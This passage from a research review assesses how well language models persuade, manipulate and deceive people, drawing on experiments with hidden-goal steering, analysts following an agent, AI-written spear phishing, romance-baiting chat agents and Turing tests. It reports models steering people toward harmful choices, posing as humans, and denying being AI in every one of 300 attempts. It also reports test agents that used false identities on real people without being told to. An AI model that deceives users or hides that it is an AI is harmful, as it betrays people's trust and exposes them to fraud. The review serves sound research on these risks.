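| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
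| Health: switched supplements | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: bought a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. In the finance studies, 65% of people switched funds under explicit steering, which is odds of about 1.87 (65 to 35). The odds with the cards were 0.54, so the odds ratio is 3.4. The ratio was 2.1 for policy and 1.4 for health. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and all three were clearly above that.

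The models had less effect on what people did with their money than on which options they said they preferred. Only the increase in staked bonuses was statistically clear, with an odds ratio of 1.5 under explicit steering (interval 1.28 to 1.81). Donations to campaign groups rose by a couple of percentage points, which could be due to chance, and purchases of supplements hardly changed.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The health result depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. Under explicit steering, more people switched sides on supplements (55%) than on policies (49%), but the odds ratio for health was lower because the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually persuasive. Gemini also seems to have handled health conversations poorly. People rated it as less helpful and more repetitive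 there than on the other topics, possibly because of its safeguards on medical advice. When it had only a hidden goal, it did no better than the cards.

These choices were not clearly harmful. Gemini argued for the safe fund with some people and the risky one with others, and each supplement had drawbacks. The studies show that a model with a hidden goal can steer people's choices, but Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low for ethical reasons, so the results don't show whether people would resist more if their savings were at risk.

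### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues compared twelve outcomes across India, the UK and the US, and each outcome differed between at least two of the countries. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. For example, Indian participants were more likely than the others to spend or donate their bonus in the health and policy studies, although fewer of them became more confident in the view they already held.

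These comparisons combine people who talked to Gemini with people who only read the cards. The results may therefore mean that Indian participants respond differently to any one-sided material, or feel differently about giving up a bonus in an online study. They are a good reason not to assume that British and American results hold everywhere, but they don't show that Gemini is more or less manipulative in one country than another.

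### More manipulation didn't mean more success

In the policy studies, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. But 49% of people switched sides under explicit steering and 46% with only the hidden goal, a difference well within the range of chance. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. In the other two domains, explicit steering worked better on some outcomes, most clearly in health.

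Some tactics may even have backfired. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it cast doubt on other sources of information or maligned a group of people. The tactics may not have caused these differences, because they were not randomly assigned. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting persuasion.

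*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in an experiment with 233 people. Participants faced imaginary decisions about shopping or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or blaming themselves for a conflict. They then talked to one of three AI agents. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of steering them to a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

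When the agent had only the hidden goal, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of financial decisions and 42% of emotional ones. Adding the list of tactics left these rates almost unchanged, at 60% and 42%. With the helpful agent, people switched in 13% of emotional decisions and either 28% or 36% of financial ones, as the results section and the abstract give different figures.

These large gaps overstate the effect of manipulation, because the helpful agent actively guided people to the good option. In the financial decisions, 32% of its users switched to that option, compared with about 5% of the manipulative agents' users. Some of the gap is therefore the benefit of good advice. The experiment had no group that decided alone, so it can't separate that benefit from the effect of manipulation. It was also small, with about 39 people for each combination of agent and type of decision,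 and participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly.

Between 76% and 87% of people found the manipulative agents helpful, depending on the agent and the type of decision. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people who talked to the agent with the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose agent had only the goal. If anything, the tactics made the manipulation easier to spot.

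### Experts who followed the agent

Professionals can also overlook an AI's influence, even on their own subject. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate whether a fictional farming cooperative's advice scheme was working and recommend whether to expand it or shut it down. The analysis involved four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to give way if the data clearly supported the other option.

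The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They therefore picked a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, the full paper on the experiment, also reports that analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

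The agent's preference about the final recommendation, which was also randomly assigned, had a smaller effect of 17 points that could be chance (p = 0.069). But the choice of method can determine the conclusion. The agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

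Nobody in this experiment came to believe anything false, and both options were reasonable, so following the agent may have been a sensible way to save time. The agent was also capable. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the study's finding that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. People have good reason to trust such a capable assistant, and the same trust would help a dishonest one mislead them. However, Anthropic didn't test a dishonest agent, and experts might well notice bad arguments for a bad option.

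The sample was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Neither problem easily explains an effect of 72 points, but the 82% is much less certain because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 50 people.

### Are newer models better at misleading people?

These studies provide little evidence of how the ability to mislead grows with capability, because they weren't designed to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues tested only Gemini 3 Pro, and the Anthropic experiment used only Claude. Liu and colleagues tested two models but gave them different questions.

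The conspiracy experiments come closest to a comparison across model generations. The effects of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 look larger than those of GPT-4o, although Costello and colleagues describe them as broadly similar. The newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, compared with 12 for the ordinary GPT-4o, and lowered it by 17 to 25 points, compared with 13. The interval for Claude when it promoted a theory (19.9 to 26.4) lies well above the one for GPT-4o (10.3 to 13.4).

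Better models may explain some of this increase, but other things changed too. The newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation, and their conversations lasted almost 10 minutes instead of 6. Their participants were also about 12 years younger on average than GPT-4o's in the second experiment. The comparison would have been much more useful if Costello and colleagues had included GPT-4o as a persuader in the fourth experiment. The increase appeared when models argued against conspiracy theories as well as for them, so if it is real, the newer models would be better at persuasion in general, rather than specifically at lying.

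Safeguards also make it harder to tell how persuasion changes with capability. GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o, but its measured effect when told to promote a conspiracy theory was −14 points. Costello and colleagues tested GPT-4o both with and without its safeguards, but GPT-5.2 only with them. The GPT-5.2 result is good evidence that a developer can build a model that rarely promotes conspiracy theories on request, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone got round its refusals.

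## How well do models deceive people in scams and when posing as humans?

A scammer only needs the target to believe something false about who is writing for long enough to click a link or send money. Researchers can count the people who click, comply or mistake a model for a human, so this kind of deception is easier to measure than a change in attitude. They can't ethically let anyone lose money, so their experiments replace the last step with something harmless.

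### Phishing emails

A phishing email poses as a legitimate message to get someone to click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested phishing emails on 112 people and found that GPT-4's emails did better than ordinary phishing but much worse than emails that people wrote using an expert method.

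In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that researched each target online and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the email. The 101 participants, mostly students and others around universities, had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They learned only in a debriefing afterwards that the emails imitated phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks.

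The table shows the percentage of people who clicked in these two trials and in two later ones.

| Trial | People | AI-written | Expert-written | Ordinary phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-4 | 112 | 30–44 | 69–79 | 19–28 |
| 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 101 | 54 | 54 | 12 |
| 2025, older people, several models | 108 | 11 | – | – |
| 2026, university staff, small open models | 7,741 | 10 | 24 | 4 |

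Heiding and colleagues considered the 2024 result a significant improvement on the year before, when AI emails had needed human help to match the experts. In 2024, letting a person correct the AI's emails made little difference (56% of people clicked with corrections and 54% without). The AI emails clearly beat ordinary phishing, but it is much less certain that they matched the experts. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from the AI emails doing roughly 28 points worse than the experts' to 28 points better.

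The gap closed partly because the experts' click rate fell from at least 69% to 54%. In 2024 the experts sent the same email about a research opportunity to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each target. An expert who researched every target might have done better.

The researchers also judged that 71% of the AI's emails needed no changes, compared with 25% in 2023. All the 2023 percentages are multiples of 25, which suggests they come from very few emails. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, so it adds no newer evidence about models.

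### Older people

Scammers often target older people, whom the 2024 trial hardly covered. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They had consented to a behavioural study about emails, and each received one to three AI-written messages. Twelve people clicked (11%, with an interval of about 6% to 18%).

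This is far below the 54% in 2024, but it doesn't show that older people are harder to fool. The 2025 emails came from templates, while the 2024 emails drew on each person's work and interests. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. Since nobody received a human-written email, the trial can't show whether AI made the phishing more effective.

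Emails by Meta's models got 8 clicks out of 91, those by xAI's Grok 3 out of 83, and those by Claude 1 out of 22. Emails by DeepSeek and GPT models got none out of 73 between them. With only 12 clicks in total, differences of this size could be due to chance, so these counts aren't enough to rank the models.

### The largest phishing trial

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) included enough people to settle some of these questions. The researchers worked with a German university that runs compulsory phishing training for its 7,741 staff. The staff didn't consent individually and couldn't opt out, although the university's administration and elected staff council had approved the training. Everyone was warned that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates.

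Personalised AI emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with about 4% for two generic emails, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but most people in the generic groups had no information about them online, and such people may click less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen staff who had an online presence. Averaging the published rates for staff of this kind gives about 10.4% for personalised emails and 5.9% for generic ones, a ratio of about 1.8. That gain is large compared with the fraction of a point that personalisation added in political persuasion.

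A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote another 100 personalised emails, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% of recipients clicked. The interval is wide (17% to 34%), but the researcher clearly beat the AI. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small open models (14 billion parameters or fewer) that an attacker could run privately. These models handled detailed information poorly, and staff with the most information online clicked least, at 6.3%, apparently because the models turned rich profiles into vaguer emails. A frontier model would probably do better, but nobody has tested one against a human expert on a comparable scale.

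AI may help attackers even if it writes no better than a human expert. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click, while the human expert's took about 29 minutes of skilled work per click.

Click rates in these trials fell after 2024 even though models got better, because the targets, warnings and kinds of email changed. The trials therefore don't show how fast models are improving at phishing.

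### A week of friendly messages

In romance-baiting scams, a scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could do the befriending.

The 22 participants, mostly from a university community, agreed to join a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers presented both partners as people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner tried to get the participant to install a harmless app.

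Participants trusted the AI more (p = 0.007 on the overall score). The difference was clear for emotional trust and felt connection, but less certain for how reliable each partner seemed. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called the AI partner "almost addictive".

The AI got 46% of participants to install its app and the human partners got 18%, presumably ten people and four people. How likely such a gap is by chance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If only two of them did, it would arise 11% of the time. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so people's preferences between the apps could also have affected the gap.

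The human partners were also a weak baseline. They came from a university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice, and that those forced to work by gangs are desperate to succeed. An AI that always has time to show interest may well outperform a person who is chatting between other tasks.

Another 10 people enrolled but left before the end. Because everyone talked to both partners, this doesn't unbalance the comparison as it would with separate groups, but those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the talkative partner. The result is decent evidence that a 2025 model could hold a stranger's trust for a week under a false identity, but only weak evidence that models do this better than professional criminals. It doesn't show how many people would hand over their savings.

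Criminals already use models for parts of their scams. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT, for example to translate messages and draft replies. None described a scam that a model ran from start to finish, and some said forced labour was still cheaper.

Some participants briefly suspected the AI partner but accepted its denials. Separately, the researchers gave the same persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked them directly whether they were AIs. None admitted it in 300 attempts. When the researchers told participants that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that the signs were noticeable earlier but participants had no reason to look for them.

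### Turing tests

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine by text. The judge knows that one of them is a machine and tries to tell which. A model that passes has made the judge believe it is human, so the test directly measures one kind of deception.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run these tests on several generations of models, so their results are the closest available evidence of a trend in deception. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used Turing's own version with 284 people, then repeated it with 205 others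 and a longer time limit. The results of the longer test come from a news report, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

| Test | Partner | Judged human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One partner, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 20 |
| | GPT-4, best prompt | 50 |
| | ELIZA | 22 |
| | Real people | 66 |
| One partner, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54 |
| | ELIZA | 22 |
| | Real people | 67 |
| One partner, later | GPT-4o with persona | 77 |
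| Human and AI together, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 |
| | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38 |
| | GPT-4o without persona | 21 |
| | ELIZA | 23 |
| Human and AI together, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56 |
| | ELIZA | 17 |

The tests include ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges can spot a bad imitation. The percentages mean different things in the two versions. With one partner, judges accepted real people only about two-thirds of the time, and GPT-4's 54% was still below that. With both partners present, the judge has to choose between them, and 50% means the judge can't tell them apart. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time.

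GPT-4o scored 77% with a persona in tests with one partner, but 21% without a persona when judges could compare it with a person. This 56-point difference for the same model is about as large as the entire apparent rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in the one-partner tests.

GPT-5 was not detectably better than GPT-4.5 at passing for human, though the test left little room for improvement. GPT-5 scored lower, but its judges had three times as long. The two models can be compared through Llama, which took part in both tests. Among participants from the same recruitment website, GPT-4.5 beat Llama by 11 points in the short test, and GPT-5 beat it by 3 in the long one. If the 396 long games were split evenly among the three systems, the 8-point difference between these leads could easily be due to chance.

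### How much the persona matters

The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without it, GPT-4.5 succeeded half as often and was not significantly better than ELIZA. The model could evidently produce convincing human chat, but it needed instructions on what would convince people. Bergen makes much the same point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

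Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, and GPT-4.5 and Llama did best with it. The scores therefore show how well these models can do with a carefully chosen prompt, which is relevant to what a determined scammer could achieve. GPT-5 wasn't one of the seven models, so another persona might have suited it better.

Judges can pick a model over a real person as the human because they look for signs of humanity that real people don't always give. Most judges made small talk, and they often cited writing style, such as a typo or a casual tone, as the reason for their choice. Judges were most accurate when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did either. People who knew more about language models were better at detecting them in the 2023 test, but that knowledge made no consistent difference in the 2026 tests.

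*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between model generations, using a task with no persona or live chat. More than 3,800 people read pairs of written answers to questions about short stories and tried to tell the human's answer from the model's. The study scored them by d′ (d-prime), where 0 means guessing and higher is better. The score fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when people had to pick out the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick out the human's.

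People still did better than guessing, but they missed some of the available clues. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation identified the source correctly 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also much better than people at identifying the source, with scores of about 2. Newer models may therefore fool people more easily while remaining detectable by software, at least when they haven't been told to disguise their style.

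Researchers told the models to pose as people in the romance-baiting study and the live Turing tests. But AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes test agents that used false identities on real people without being told to, though the attempts failed.

### Does hiding the AI make it more persuasive?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with Jung, in which a language model persuaded people less when they believed it was human. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people distrust machines. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a model that always argued against their view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less.

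Tomaino and Jung attribute this to people seeing no point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said that it has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in advance. People who don't expect to change the other side's mind put less effort into defending their own view, so they resist the other side's arguments less.

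The debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* fit this finding. About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Across the study, people who thought they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who thought they had faced a human. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and some people may have decided that their opponent was an AI because it argued so well.

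By contrast, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that when Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, belief fell further among those who thought their partner was human. The study, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), reports that people found the partner labelled as an AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide. They also argued back slightly more with it, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.06).

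The topic may explain the conflict. Few people mind being wrong about when to exercise, so they may be willing to listen to an AI. Someone who suspects the authorities of lying about a pandemic may see a company's chatbot as one more official voice. AI can persuade people with or without the label, since *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that the conversations still reduced these beliefs when people thought the AI was human.

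So a campaign that wants to win an argument has no clear reason to hide that it is using a chatbot, and hiding it might make the campaign less persuasive on everyday questions. A romance scammer has to hide it, because the victim's trust depends on believing they are talking to a person.

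## Do the experimental effects appear in ordinary life?

The phishing trial on university staff sent emails to their own inboxes during their normal work. Almost every other result so far comes from people recruited and paid to read a message or talk to a chatbot. A model that shifts opinion by ten points in such a study may have much less effect on people who haven't agreed to listen.

### What a paid experiment supplies

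Political scientists often divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that studies of language models almost always measure only the second step. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) make the same criticism in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, and add that experiments that make people see a message leave out whether they regard political outreach by AI as legitimate.

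Participants in experiments are paid to pay attention, so one who gets bored usually has to keep going or give up the money, whereas someone at home can close the window. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu about a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 out of 8,000 people, less than 1%, were willing to talk politics with an AI. The figure is second-hand and the commentary doesn't explain how the 8,000 people were approached, so it only hints at how far engagement could fall outside experiments.

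Participants in experiments also listen willingly and often have little reason to suspect an agenda, whereas a voter who gets a text from a campaign knows what the campaign wants. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before their conversation that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its exact instructions. The card made the chatbot about 6 to 8 points less persuasive, even though the researchers had picked policy issues on which people had been easy to persuade. Another disclosure screen made no detectable difference. Knowing the speaker's motive seems to matter more than knowing that the speaker is an AI, since Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that called itself human and one that said it was an AI.

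The researcher also picks one topic, the chatbot sticks to it, and nobody argues the other side. Outside the study, a participant might talk to a sceptical friend or see an advert from the opposing campaign.

The gap between changing people's opinions and changing their actions looks like a smaller obstacle. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real UK petitions, and the conversations had sizable effects on behaviour. But the petition, like the charity donation in the expert contest, came at the end of a conversation that researchers had arranged.

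### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

One experiment takes away most of these advantages. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
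- The third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a binary version of the policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The open conversation had about the effect that other survey experiments would predict, equivalent to 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The participants were therefore not unusually hard to persuade, so something else must explain the covert chatbot's weak effect.

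The covert effect could also be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and people's first and final ratings correlated at 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.085 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the effect of one open conversation.

Timing makes the contrast look a little larger than it is. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect was presumably fresh, while any effect of what the covert chatbot said in the first week had nearly two months to fade.

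The result's implications for other chatbots depend on how often users discussed the policy. If everyone who discussed it with the covert chatbot shifted as much as people did in the open conversation (0.36 standard deviations), an average shift of 0.034 would mean that about 9% of users discussed it (0.034 / 0.36). If half of users discussed it, the average shift among them would be 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

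If the policy hardly ever came up, the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people, and it might do much better on a subject that people ask about every week, such as their health or their money. If it came up often, covert arguments in the middle of other tasks are weak. The average shift is consistent with both explanations, and only a count of the conversations that touched on the policy could show which is right.

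Other evidence makes a lack of opportunities a more likely explanation. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment, led by Jillian Fisher, in which participants acted as a city mayor. They divided a budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, discussed it with a politically biased chatbot, and then made a final version. After a few exchanges, people tended to mirror the chatbot's bias, whatever their own party. Anthropic's experiment on professional analysts also found a large covert influence. In both experiments, the model influenced the same decision that people were asking it for help with.

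Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a single policy. But the company behind a popular assistant wouldn't need a large effect on each person. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots together had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and one percent of that is 1.2 million people. At that scale, the difference between a one-point effect and no effect matters a great deal, and 3,160 participants are too few to tell the two apart.

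### Voters in three elections

A December 2025 study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues was closer to real politics than the standard experiment. Voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in an actual election.

Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that before the 2024 US presidential election, the chatbots moved people almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris when they supported her and just over 2 points towards Donald Trump when they supported him. Opinion shifted by about 10 points before both the Canadian federal election and the Polish presidential election of 2025, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that about 1,500 people took part in Canada and 2,100 in Poland,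 and that some of the effect remained a month later.

Most Americans had presumably heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could add little. If so, persuasion is hardest in the kind of election people worry about most, and easier when the candidates are less familiar. The effects of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots would also partly cancel out. If the effects simply add up, a voter who talked to both would end up less than 2 points closer to Harris.

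The participants were voters with an election ahead of them, so the study shows that persuasion isn't limited to policies people have never considered. It doesn't show that voters would seek out such a conversation, because the researchers recruited them and arranged the chat. The study also measured candidate preference on a scale, and a shift of a few points will often leave a person's vote unchanged.

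### Chatbots compared with political adverts

Myers and Rosenbluth, in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that a brief conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as a traditional television advert. This is a low baseline, because adverts for presidential candidates have very little effect. If the figure refers to the American result of almost 4 points, the advert's effect was about 1 point.

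Chen and colleagues compared chatbots and videos in the same experiments and found no such gap. In their first experiment, 5,198 Americans either watched an unrelated video, watched a video of a teacher arguing for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, a little over half of each one's effect on a broader index of immigration attitudes remained.

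The three-minute video was a demanding comparison because the researchers had chosen it for its large effect in earlier work. Their second experiment therefore used adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The adverts still did at least as well as the chatbot. Chatbots were ahead in the 2026 experiments, which used newer models, but their lead of about 7 points on immigration was far short of fourfold.

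A campaign would care more about the cost of persuading each voter. Chen and colleagues estimated this at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. If a conversation raises support by 13 percentage points, each completed chatbot conversation would cost roughly $6 to $10. Running the model accounts for a few cents of that at most, since the conversation is only a few hundred words long. A more persuasive model would lower the cost per voter persuaded, but not the cost of reaching people.

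Chen and colleagues also judged that traditional methods were much easier to scale up. A campaign can show an advert to millions of people who didn't ask to see it, but a chatbot conversation requires each person to reply. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. The number of people a message persuades therefore usually depends more on how many see it than on how persuasive it is.

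### The covert experiment on Reddit

The closest thing to a test on unsuspecting people is a notorious study by researchers at the University of Zurich, who secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView. Users of this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, reports that the AI-written comments were better at changing minds than those of human users.

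The measure of success came from the forum itself. When a comment changes the view of the person who started the discussion, that person can award it a "delta". The researchers counted how many of their comments earned one. They tried three approaches:

- generic comments, written from the post alone
- personalised comments, for which a second model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts
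- comments by a model that the researchers had trained on earlier comments that won deltas.

The researchers' draft paper reported success rates of 18% for personalised comments, 17% for generic ones and 9% for the specially trained model, compared with about 3% for human users. Personalisation added one percentage point, which could easily be chance. That fits the larger experiments on political persuasion, where personalisation also added little.

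The comparison with human users is less impressive than it looks. People comment on the forum for many reasons, and many write only a line or two, so the 3% isn't the success rate of people seriously trying to persuade. A delta is partly a public courtesy, and people award it for small concessions as well as for changing their minds. Most importantly, everyone who starts a discussion there has asked to hear the other side. The people in the study were unpaid and hadn't signed a consent form, but, as in an experiment, they were attentive, willing to listen and focused on a single topic. They did see opposing views, though, since anyone could reply.

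The researchers did not get consent from the people they were trying to persuade. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article by Linch (2026) for the research organisation Forethought, lists some of the model's false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some of the model's success may have come from deceiving people about who it was. The researchers abandoned their plan to publish after a public backlash, so other scientists have only the draft.

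Linch argues that the lies make the study more realistic, because anyone using AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. This is true, and the ethical experiments can't test such lies, because they can't let a model invent a tragedy to win sympathy from someone who doesn't know about the study. But the study's comparison group is still weak.

### Influence operations

Covert government propaganda might show what models can do, because it isn't subject to ethics review. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the use of ChatGPT in operations from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. The first report covered five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one small community, to 6, for those that provoke a government response or violence. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that none of the five scored above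 2. Many of the operators got no replies from other people, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

Those ratings describe 2024, when models were much weaker, and they measure how far posts spread rather than whether readers changed their minds. They also cover only the operations that OpenAI caught. An operation that used private conversations with a few hundred chosen people would leave much less evidence than one that posted in bulk on social media.

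More recent reports show wider use of AI but don't measure its effects. AISI lists extremist groups that use AI to scale up recruitment, influence operations that use it to write quickly in many languages, and state-linked actors who use it to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. AISI cautions that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

The IT workers are the most informative of these cases, because an employer who hires someone under a false identity has been deceived and harmed. It isn't clear how many of the workers would have been hired without AI. A fraudster can profit from one success in a hundred attempts, while a propagandist has to persuade a large number of people, so models could well cause serious harm through fraud long before they visibly affect public opinion.

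### The 2026 American midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked in the world as it does in studies, the elections of November 2026 should have shown signs of it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Republicans lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the adverts had produced a late swing that the polls missed, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead.

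This is weak evidence about language models, because using AI to make video adverts more cheaply has little to do with a model's ability to win an argument in conversation. Parties also lose elections for many reasons. The result counts against a huge Republican advantage from AI, but the experiments gave no reason to expect one.

The chatbots that campaigns used to text voters are a better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with them. Among them was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and, in some cases, to try to change their minds.

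According to Tadepalli, one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If the chatbot had the same effect on everyone who replied as the open conversation had in Kalla's experiment, which is a very generous assumption, it would win over 21% of them, or about 360 voters (0.36% of those targeted).

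The few who stayed for an hour gave the chatbot far more time than participants give in a typical experiment, so some people were interested, though they may already have been supporters. The 1.7% would also be easier to interpret alongside the reply rate for texts from human volunteers, because people ignore those too.

### Does missing evidence mean missing ability?

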